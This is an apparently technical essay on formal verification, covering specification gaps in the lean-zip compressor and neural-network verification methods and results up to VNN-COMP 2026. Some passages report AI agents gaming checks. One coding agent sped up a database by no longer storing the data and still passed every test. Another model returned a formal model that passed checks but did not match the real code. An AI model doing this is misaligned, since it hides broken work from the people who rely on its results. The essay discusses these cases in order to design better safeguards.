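Lean-zip's theorem is useful because it means that compression never loses data when the input is below one gigabyte. But the theorem would also hold if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, which would save no space. Lean-zip does make files smaller, but people know this from running it, not from the theorem.

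The obvious addition is to require the output to follow the zlib format. This requires a formal definition of the format, a relation Encodes(s, d) that holds when s is a valid compressed form of d. Senjak (2018) wrote such a definition in Coq for Deflate, the compression format inside zlib. The official standard is in English, so nobody can prove that a formal definition matches it. Senjak tested his definition instead.

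Requiring the output to follow the Deflate format does not ensure compression, because Deflate allows blocks of uncompressed data and a program could put everything in them. The specification also cannot require every input to shrink. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two inputs would have to share an output, and decompress could not return both. The specification can require that no input grows by more than a small amount and that particular kinds of input, such as long runs of one byte, shrink to a stated size. Performance on ordinary files has to be measured with benchmarks. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents that sped up lean-zip while Lean rechecked the proof after every change. After these changes, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library, though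 other libraries were faster than both.

The theorem also covers only files produced by `compress`, while an attacker can send anything. In *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4*, Porto and Vieira de Melo proved, in addition to the round trip, that any message their parser accepts is exactly what their serializer would write for the parsed result. That requirement would be too strict for compression, since many valid files can hold the same data, but the theorem can use `Encodes` instead of the serializer.

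| Requirement | Faulty program it rules out |
|---|---|
| decompress(compress(d, v)) = d | Loses data |
| Encodes(compress(d, v), d) | Returns its input unchanged |
| Size limits, including for inputs that should shrink | Wraps the data without compressing it |
| decompress(s) = d ⇒ Encodes(s, d) | Accepts corrupt files |
| Encodes(s, d) ⇒ decompress(s) = d | Rejects valid files from other compressors |
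| A memory limit for every input | Crashes on a file that claims to be enormous |

The last fault occurred in lean-zip. The agents had proved nothing about its archive parser, which used the size given in a file's header without checking it. As a result, a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

The second column of the table suggests a general test for a theorem, which is whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy it. Andrews and Zhang adopted this test for their proofs about CPython. At first they had asked their agents only to prove at least one thing about every function. The proofs were all correct, but fewer than half of the functions that a reviewer checked had adequate theorems. One theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is true even of a function that always crashes.

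The test is also worth applying to strong specifications. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, whose decoding table has a row for each state. Each row gives a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a baseline that the decoder adds to those bits to get the next state. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of rows, that every next state exists, and that for each symbol in use, exactly one of its rows leads to any given state. These properties rule out many mistakes, but swapping two whole rows leaves all four true, and the decoder would then output the wrong symbols for files from any other compressor. The author also used the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard as ordinary tests, which would catch this error.

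### Does the model match what runs?

Formal models often omit things that can go wrong in practice. In Andrews and Zhang's Lean model of Python's JSON encoder, every request for memory succeeds, which led to a valid proof of a claim that was false for real Python.

A formal model can also describe a different program from the one intended. Tolmach and Klaus recount how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of the database Etcd in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm from the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. A formal model of another system, ZooKeeper, added votes to a set and so kept old ones, which the real code overwrites. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

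In lean-zip, Lean compiles the same code that the proof covers, but the proof does not cover Lean's runtime, which had a bug. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes and computed that sum in 64-bit arithmetic. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. A crafted ZIP file could trigger this bug. The agent that found it ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory errors in the verified code.

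Tolmach and Klaus recommend generating the model of the program with a mechanical translator based on a defined semantics, rather than having a language model write one from the code. If that is not possible, running the model and the program on the same generated inputs will catch some differences. Proofs about the compiled program, such as those by Leip and by the Anthropic and Theorem project, need no model of the source code but still depend on a model of the processor and operating system.

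### Do cheap proofs only move the work?

Tolmach and Klaus call specification the new bottleneck because a proof cannot start until somebody has made a series of choices. For a shared queue, these include whether "correct" covers the order of the items, whether memory can run out, and which operations other threads can interrupt. They doubt AI can be left to make such decisions. In one study they cite, language models wrote specifications for the verification tool Verus that left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

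Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, agrees that the challenge moves to the specification but regards this as progress, because writing one is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. Figures from seL4 support his claim, since its refinement proofs are more than 30 times as long as its abstract specification. Theorem Labs go further and generate the specification automatically when the task is to preserve the behaviour of existing code, such as when translating a program into another language. Optimising a function is another such task, and the old version serves as the specification.

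Kleppmann is right about the total amount of work, at least for software that has an older version or a precise standard to match. For new software, comparing line counts makes his case look stronger than it is. The seL4 team had to keep changing its specifications during the proof, and the people doing the proof understood why each change was necessary. If an agent does the proof and can edit the specification, it may drop a requirement without anyone knowing. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and its version passed every test.

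One sensible approach is to keep the specification in a file the agent cannot edit, so that it has to request any change it needs. Many of the seL4 changes fixed real bugs, so these requests deserve the same attention as bug reports.

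## Stating what a trained network must do

Verifying a machine learning system can mean verifying the code that trained the network, the code that runs it, or the function its weights compute. The first two are ordinary software, so the methods described so far apply to them. But a proof about either does not show that the network behaves well, which requires someone to state a property of the function itself. Stating such a property is fairly easy for a network whose inputs are five measurements and very hard for one whose inputs are camera images.

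### Training code, running code and weights

Training code repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A wrong gradient often just makes training go badly, which noisy data or poor settings can also do, so a bug can go unnoticed for a long time. Selsam, Liang and Dill avoided this problem by writing a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proving its gradients correct (*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, 2017).

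Their introductory example is the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer thinks its gradient is 1/(1 + eˣ). The proof gets stuck at this goal:

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The two sides are equal only at x = 0. The right-hand side, which Lean derived from the rules of calculus, is the formula the programmer should have used.

Certigrad estimates gradients from random samples, and its main theorem is that these estimates are correct on average. The researchers took the rules of calculus as axioms and used an unverified library, Eigen, for matrix arithmetic, so both belong to the trusted base. A network they trained with Certigrad on handwritten digits performed about as well as one trained with the widely used library TensorFlow.

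The theorem holds for any training examples. If somebody had labelled every 3 as an 8, Certigrad would still have computed correct gradients and trained a network to read 3s as 8s.

For the code that runs a network, correctness means

for all weights W and inputs x: run(W, x) = f_W(x)

where f_W is the function that the weights W define. This covers every possible set of weights, including those of a network that steers into oncoming traffic, so it cannot separate safe networks from dangerous ones.

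Proofs about running code still matter, because a property of the function is of little use if the computer runs something else. *TorchLean* (2026), which presents a Lean framework for building and verifying networks, gives the example of a robustness proof about a wrongly exported network. The proof is valid but concerns a different computation from the intended one. Automatic tools for verifying ordinary software cannot yet reliably check neural network code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight of these tools on 912 examples and found that they often returned wrong answers and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

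No programmer chose the weights with a reason in mind, so a proof about them has no ready-made invariant to work from. The counterpart of an invariant would be a statement about a layer's outputs that holds for every input the property covers and implies the postcondition. If the property is true, such a statement exists, because one could list all the outputs those inputs produce at that layer, but it is hard to find one short enough to use.

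The aircraft networks described below have 300 ReLUs in six layers. A statement about the values after the third layer would describe a region in about 50 dimensions, and no one chose any of those dimensions to represent anything. The ReLUs up to that point have about 2¹⁵⁰ on-off combinations, and an exact description would need a separate case for each combination that occurs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call such networks "incomprehensible to humans" and conclude that only automatic tools can verify them. Retraining adds to the problem because it can change every weight at once, whereas most of the reasoning behind an ordinary program still holds after programmers change it.

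### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often verify is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues define it for an input x and a distance δ as follows:

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ label(f(x′)) = label(f(x))

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the label is the answer with the best score.

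Take a network that reads the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and decides which is brighter. Its scores are

left = max(0, a − b)
right = max(0, b − a)

and the higher score wins. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the scores are 0.2 and 0, so the answer is "left". If each pixel can change by at most δ = 0.05, a − b is still at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. "Left" therefore wins for every allowed change, and the network is robust at this input. With δ = 0.15 it is not, because a = 0.45 and b = 0.55 give "right".

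Cordeiro and colleagues use a version that limits how far the scores can move instead of requiring the same label. With δ = 0.05, the left score can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, so the label never changes, but the network would fail a rule that no score may move by more than 0.05.

The largest safe δ depends on the input. Katz and colleagues tested one of the aircraft networks at five arbitrarily chosen points. For one of them, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 did. For three others, the network was robust up to 0.1, the largest distance they tried.

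For images, a common choice of δ is 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to one step in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A 32 × 32 pixel picture has 3,072 colour values, so up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures lie within this distance, a number with 1,466 digits. Yet a second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, will almost certainly fall outside that distance, because slight movement changes many pixels by more than one step.

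Local robustness doesn't require the network's answer to be correct. A network that labels every picture a cat is robust at every input and every distance. The property is informative only alongside evidence that the network classifies the original pictures correctly.

### A collision-avoidance property

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of more than two gigabytes that gave the best advice for each situation. They trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, as a possible replacement that would fit on certified aircraft hardware.

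Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to it, its heading ψ relative to the drone's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because the developers trained one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach similar altitudes.

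Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it is:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

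They proved the property for all 42 networks they tested. They left out three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft were at least a minute from reaching similar altitudes.

The formula covers far fewer situations than the sentence describing it. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. The strongest advice is to turn at three degrees per second, which is of little help by then. The formula also covers only half of the nearly head-on courses. Headings run from −π to π, and an intruder at ψ = −3.12 is flying almost straight at the drone, but the formula excludes it by requiring ψ ≥ 3.10. Judging a proof about a network requires working through the numbers like this, because the proof establishes only what the formula covers.

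When a network fails a property, the property itself may be wrong. The second property says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, but they later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The eighth property failed because a network's output differed from the original table, and in that case they planned to retrain the network.

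### Writing the property for a verifier

Most network verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB and networks in a file format called ONNX. In VNN-LIB 2.0, leaving out the line that gives the version, the third property looks like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 1500.0) (<= X[0] 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.06)  (<= X[1] 0.06)))
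(assert (and (>= X[2] 3.10)   (<= X[2] 3.141592)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 980.0)  (<= X[3] 1200.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[4] 960.0)  (<= X[4] 1200.0)))

(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

The last assertion negates the property the user wants to prove, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. An answer of "unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. The upper limits on heading and speed keep the verifier from returning an impossible encounter. Users also have to rescale the numbers in the file the same way the network's training data was rescaled.

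Input limits that contradict each other, such as a lower limit of 1800 and an upper limit of 1500, make the verifier return "unsat" whatever the network does. Users can catch this by deleting the output assertion and running the file again. If the limits are consistent, the verifier should then find an input.

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB language had no exact grammar or semantics, and verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that removes these limits.

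| What a user may want to state | How version 2.0 expresses it |
|---|---|
| How one network's answers to two inputs compare | A second network declaration marked "equal-to" the first |
| A retrained or compressed network agrees with the old one | A second declaration marked "isomorphic-to": same structure, different weights |
| The network reads an image and a list of facts about it | Several inputs or outputs, each with its own name |
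| A value inside the network stays within limits | A declaration of a hidden value |
| Whether the numbers are exact or rounded | A numeric type for every variable |

With version 1.0, people compared two runs of a network by merging two copies of it into one file, so the file they verified differed from the one they deployed. The verifier also could not reuse results about one copy for the other. The numeric type "real" explicitly permits ignoring rounding, so a reader can see from the file that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

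Roy and colleagues formalised the new language in Agda, another proof assistant. They could not do the same for ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Instead, they list the information VNN-LIB needs about a network format and define the meaning of a property in terms of that information. A verifier's developers and users therefore still have to agree on what function an ONNX file computes.

Version 2.0 of the language spread quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the competition's main part was available in version 2.0, and that four other benchmarks were available only in that version.

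Some properties are still awkward to write in VNN-LIB. Each pixel needs a lower and an upper limit, so a robustness property for an image of 784 pixels takes over 1,500 comparisons, and every further image needs another set. Languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let users write the property once and apply it to a whole collection of images. VNN-LIB also has no sines or cosines, so one power-grid benchmark builds the trigonometry into the network.

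### Requirements about the world

Consider the requirement that a car's vision system recognise every pedestrian. It seems to have the same form as the other properties:

for all images x: Pedestrian(x) ⇒ f(x) = "pedestrian"

A pedestrian is as hard to define in pixels as a cat. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that defining a pedestrian as a head, torso, arms and legs in a suitable arrangement only replaces one undefined concept with four others. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that a method that could find the pedestrians in an image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem, so the network would be unnecessary.

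Even a requirement with an exact real-world meaning can be hard to express as constraints on a network's inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. For example, a network may receive the state of a switch as 0 for off or 1 for on. The usual constraint, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, also allows 0.97, so a verifier may report a counterexample that no switch can produce. Requiring x = 0 or x = 1 is exact, but ten switches then give 1,024 combinations.

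The gap is much wider for cameras. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns a robot whose camera moves by a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Its designers work out the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, then ask whether the network gives the same answer for every image within those limits. A real movement changes the pixels together, but the limits let all 5,376 values vary independently, so they include a huge number of images that no camera position would produce.

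### Ways round the missing specification

One solution is to verify only networks whose inputs are physical measurements. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. The network reads the gap p and the relative speed v and returns an acceleration. Its property is

p > v²/(2B) ⇒ f(p, v) ≤ −B

where B is a fixed braking strength. If the car is closing in at 20 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared, v²/(2B) is 40 metres. This is how much the gap shrinks before braking at strength B removes the difference in speed. If the gap is more than 40 metres and the network brakes at least that hard, the cars do not collide. The network property thus leads to a property of the whole system, which none of the ten aircraft properties does by itself.

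The proof assumes the measurements are right. If a sensor reports 45 metres when the gap is 35, the network may brake at strength B, as the property requires, and the car will still crash. If a second network estimates the gap from camera images, that network has to solve the perception problem. A car that always brakes would also satisfy the property.

Another approach is to compare several runs of a network, which avoids having to define the right answer. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a search should not return a smaller number for a broader search. For vision, *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests object permanence, which means that things should not vanish from one moment to the next. Verifiers for image networks did not handle sequences over time, which was an obstacle to checking this property.

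Properties that compare runs of a network can expose faults, but a network that always gives the same answer satisfies many of them. They also take a lot of computation to prove, because comparing two runs requires two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks. They had to limit how much the scores could change rather than require identical labels, because any network that gives more than one answer has inputs on the border between two answers, where an arbitrarily small change switches the label.

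A third approach is to train a network that generates the images. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, wanted to check a network P that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They trained a generator G that takes the distance d and the car's angle a and produces an image of 16 × 16 pixels. The property then needs no definition of a lane marker:

for all d and a in a given range: |P(G(d, a)) − d| < 0.25

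The limit is 0.25 metres. The verifier has to search two dimensions instead of 256, and a counterexample gives the engineers a distance and angle at which the estimate is wrong. Serrano and colleagues divided the range into 400 cells and checked each separately.

The result applies only to images that G can produce. If G never draws a shadow across the road, the proof does not cover shadows. Serrano and colleagues trained both networks on the same 10,000 simulated images, so anything missing from those images could be missing from both. They accept that this adds a statistical element to the guarantee. *CAMUS* proposes putting the simulator itself into the property, which would remove the errors of a learned generator. But this would require a mathematical description of the simulator, and the simulator's images may still differ from those of a real camera.

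Other researchers train a network to recognise the condition they cannot define. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this for an Audi network that chooses where a car should drive next. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the idea and suggests that regulators could publish such "specification networks". With a specification network g, the pedestrian requirement becomes

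for all images x: g(x) = "pedestrian" ⇒ f(x) = "pedestrian"

This is a precise statement about two functions, but if g misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the property allows f to miss the same person, and a proof would not reveal the error. Testing g on labelled photographs estimates how often this happens. A report of such a proof should therefore include g's error rate and the kinds of photograph used in the tests.

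## Computing a proof for a trained network

Once someone has stated a property of a trained network precisely, a computer can search for a proof without further help. If the network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and the property consists of linear inequalities, as with the aircraft networks, the computer will always prove or disprove the property given enough time.

A program can prove or disprove a property of a ReLU network because each ReLU has only two states: active, when it returns its input unchanged, and inactive, when it returns zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU turns the network into a single linear formula, and each state adds a linear condition on the input. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then determine whether any input meets all the conditions and breaks the property. A program that checks every combination of states will either find a counterexample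 or show that none exists. Rice's theorem rules out such a method for ordinary programs, but not for ReLU networks, because each network is a finite collection of linear formulas.

Computing a proof is difficult because ReLU states can combine in so many ways. The range of inputs often determines a ReLU's state in advance, but k undecided ReLUs can still produce up to 2ᵏ cases. If all 300 ReLUs in an aircraft network were undecided, there could be up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

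Probably no fast method works for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for thousands of others, and nobody has found one. One NP-complete problem is finding values that make a logical formula true, and a small network can encode it. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The condition "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds up one term of the first kind for each condition and one of the second kind for each input. Its output is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the formula, so the property "the output is always above 0" holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

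*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that, for this reason, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness but remain sound. They compute bounds on the network's output that are guaranteed to be correct but may be too loose to prove the property.

### Interval and linear bounds

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

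The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. It is true, because y is 0 for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5.

The simplest bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value of each unit, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which does not prove the property. These interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, but they do not account for both ReLUs depending on the same x. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5.

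The bounds on each layer serve the same purpose as a program's invariants. Nobody has to devise them, but they may be too weak to prove the property, and fixing that takes more computation.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

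for any α from 0 to 1. The first ReLU adds to y, so an upper bound on y needs its upper line, which is (x + 1)/2. The second ReLU reduces y, so it needs the lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together they give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its highest value is at one end of the range. It depends on α:

| α | Upper bound as a formula | Highest value for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
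| 0 | 0.5 + x/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 + x/4 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 − x/2 | 1.5 |

The best choice of α gives a bound of 0.75, which is tighter than the interval bound but still above 0.6. No α gives a lower bound than this because, at x = 0.5, the lines allow the first ReLU to be 0.75 and the second to be 0, although the real network returns 0.5 there. A bad choice of α gives a looser bound than intervals do.

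Several verifiers, including CORA from Munich and PyRAT from the French research centre CEA, use zonotopes instead. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The usual zonotope method gives a ReLU's upper and lower lines the same slope, u/(u − l). For the second ReLU the slope is 1/4, so the method gives 0.875.

### Branch and bound

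To get a better bound, the verifier can split the problem at x = 0, where the first ReLU changes state:

- If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs return 0, so y = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x, so y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). With α = 1 this is y ≤ 0.5.

Both values are below 0.6, which proves the property. In the second case the other ReLU is still undecided, but the bound is good enough that the verifier doesn't have to split on it. Skipping unnecessary splits makes larger networks manageable.

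Interval bounds can also prove the property if the verifier cuts the range of x into pieces. On a piece from a to b, with a at least 0.5, they give y ≤ b − (a − 0.5), which is 0.5 plus the width of the piece. Five pieces are enough to prove y ≤ 0.6: one from −1 to 0.6 and four of width 0.1. Proving y ≤ 0.51 takes 50 pieces, and no finite number of pieces can prove y ≤ 0.5, although it is also true. The linear bounds prove all three with the same single split.

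A typical branch-and-bound verifier works like this:

1. It looks for a counterexample by starting from some allowed inputs and moving them step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the property.
2. If that fails, it computes a bound for the whole range of inputs. If the bound satisfies the property, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either at an undecided ReLU or by halving the range of an input, and computes a bound for each half.
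4. It drops every case that it has proved and splits the others again.
5. It stops when no cases are left, when it finds a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

Splitting the inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce too many cases to check, so verifiers for image networks normally split on ReLUs.

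### How α,β-CROWN combines them

The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It runs both on graphics processors (GPUs), which can work on many cases at once. The α in its name is the slope in the table above. A network has a separate α for every undecided ReLU, and the verifier adjusts them together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. In the example, it would move α towards 1/2 before the split and towards 1 after it. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without losing soundness.

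Each β lets the bound use the assumption made in a split. In the example, the split directly limits x, but in a deep network it limits the input z of some hidden unit, while the final bound is a formula in the network's inputs. Suppose z ranges from −1 to 1 before the split, and the branch where z ≥ 0 has the bound y ≤ 1 − z. Without the assumption that z ≥ 0, this only gives y ≤ 2. But in this branch βz cannot be negative for any β ≥ 0, so y ≤ 1 − z + βz is also true. With β = 1, the bound becomes y ≤ 1. The verifier tunes each β along with the α's.

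In their report on the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list several further techniques in α,β-CROWN. The verifier adds cutting planes, which are inequalities linking several units at once. For small networks, it can use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to solve the problem. It also splits on functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid and the sine. A technique called Clip-and-Verify, new in 2025, discards parts of a case that the bounds have already proved safe. According to the developers, it more than halved the time needed to verify the stability of neural network controllers.

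### Reluplex and Marabou

Katz and colleagues had earlier approached the problem with an SMT solver called Reluplex. SMT solvers automatically search for values that satisfy a set of constraints. A standard one treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases and, as Albarghouthi explains, may end up trying every combination. Reluplex delays these choices as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily disagree while the solver repairs one violation at a time.

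For the example, Reluplex would look for a counterexample with y at least 0.6. Let f₁ and f₂ stand for the outputs of the two ReLUs. A run could begin like this:

| Step | x | f₁ | f₂ | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is 0, which is too low |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | f₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Raise x | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | f₂ should be ReLU(0.1) = 0.1 |
| Raise f₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | y is 0.5, which is too low |

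The last three steps then repeat, with x higher by 0.1 each time. After five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits on it. If x ≤ 0, y cannot be above 0. If x ≥ 0, Reluplex also splits on the second ReLU and finds that y is at most 0.5 in either of that ReLU's states. No counterexample exists, so the property holds. When a counterexample does exist, the repairs sometimes reach it without any split, as in Katz and colleagues' own worked example.

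Reluplex also tightens the limits on its variables as it goes, which often settles further ReLUs. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the split responsible. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the last three at once.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi on eight simple problems about the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the SMT solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three, all within about a second, but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

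Reluplex still took days on harder properties. The first of the ten aircraft properties limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of more than four and a half days, with 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved each of the 45 corresponding problems in under three seconds. PyRAT used a GPU and hardware that was nine years newer, but a speedup that large must come mostly from better algorithms.

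*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound. Reluplex splits on ReLUs, and its bounding step checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution. It seems to have no rule for exploring the most promising cases first, and adding one is one way later verifiers could improve on it.

Its successor, Marabou, uses the same approach and also handles other piecewise-linear functions. It can output its proofs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have worked on a separate program that checks them. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition. The main entrant from the SMT tradition was NeuralSAT, which records the combinations of ReLU states that led to contradictions so it never tries them again.

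### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared network verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers. The organisers ran them all on rented machines of equal cost and presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July.

Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for answering "unknown", crashing or timing out, and −150 for a wrong answer. The points on each benchmark, a set of related instances, are then rescaled so that the best verifier gets 100.

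The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run it through the network. A false proof isn't penalised unless somebody finds a counterexample, so the verifiers may have made more errors than were recorded.

The main part of the competition had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The table shows how many problems the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved in eight of the benchmarks.

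| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises an unmanned aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Recognises small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
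| CIFAR-100 | Recognises small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Recognises pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| cGAN | Draws a vehicle and estimates its distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | Recognises photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers did much better on VGGNet16 than on transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units almost fixed. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and linear bounds are looser on a product than on a ReLU. On the traffic-sign networks, which round their internal values to +1 or −1, verifiers solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples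 rather than proving the property.

Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the problems. Selected results were:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
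| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Splitting probably accounts for much of that difference, but SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, and some benchmark designers had removed the problems that plain linear bounds could solve.

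The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, is a sign that such tools have become easier to build. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

### Wrong answers, and what changed since 2025

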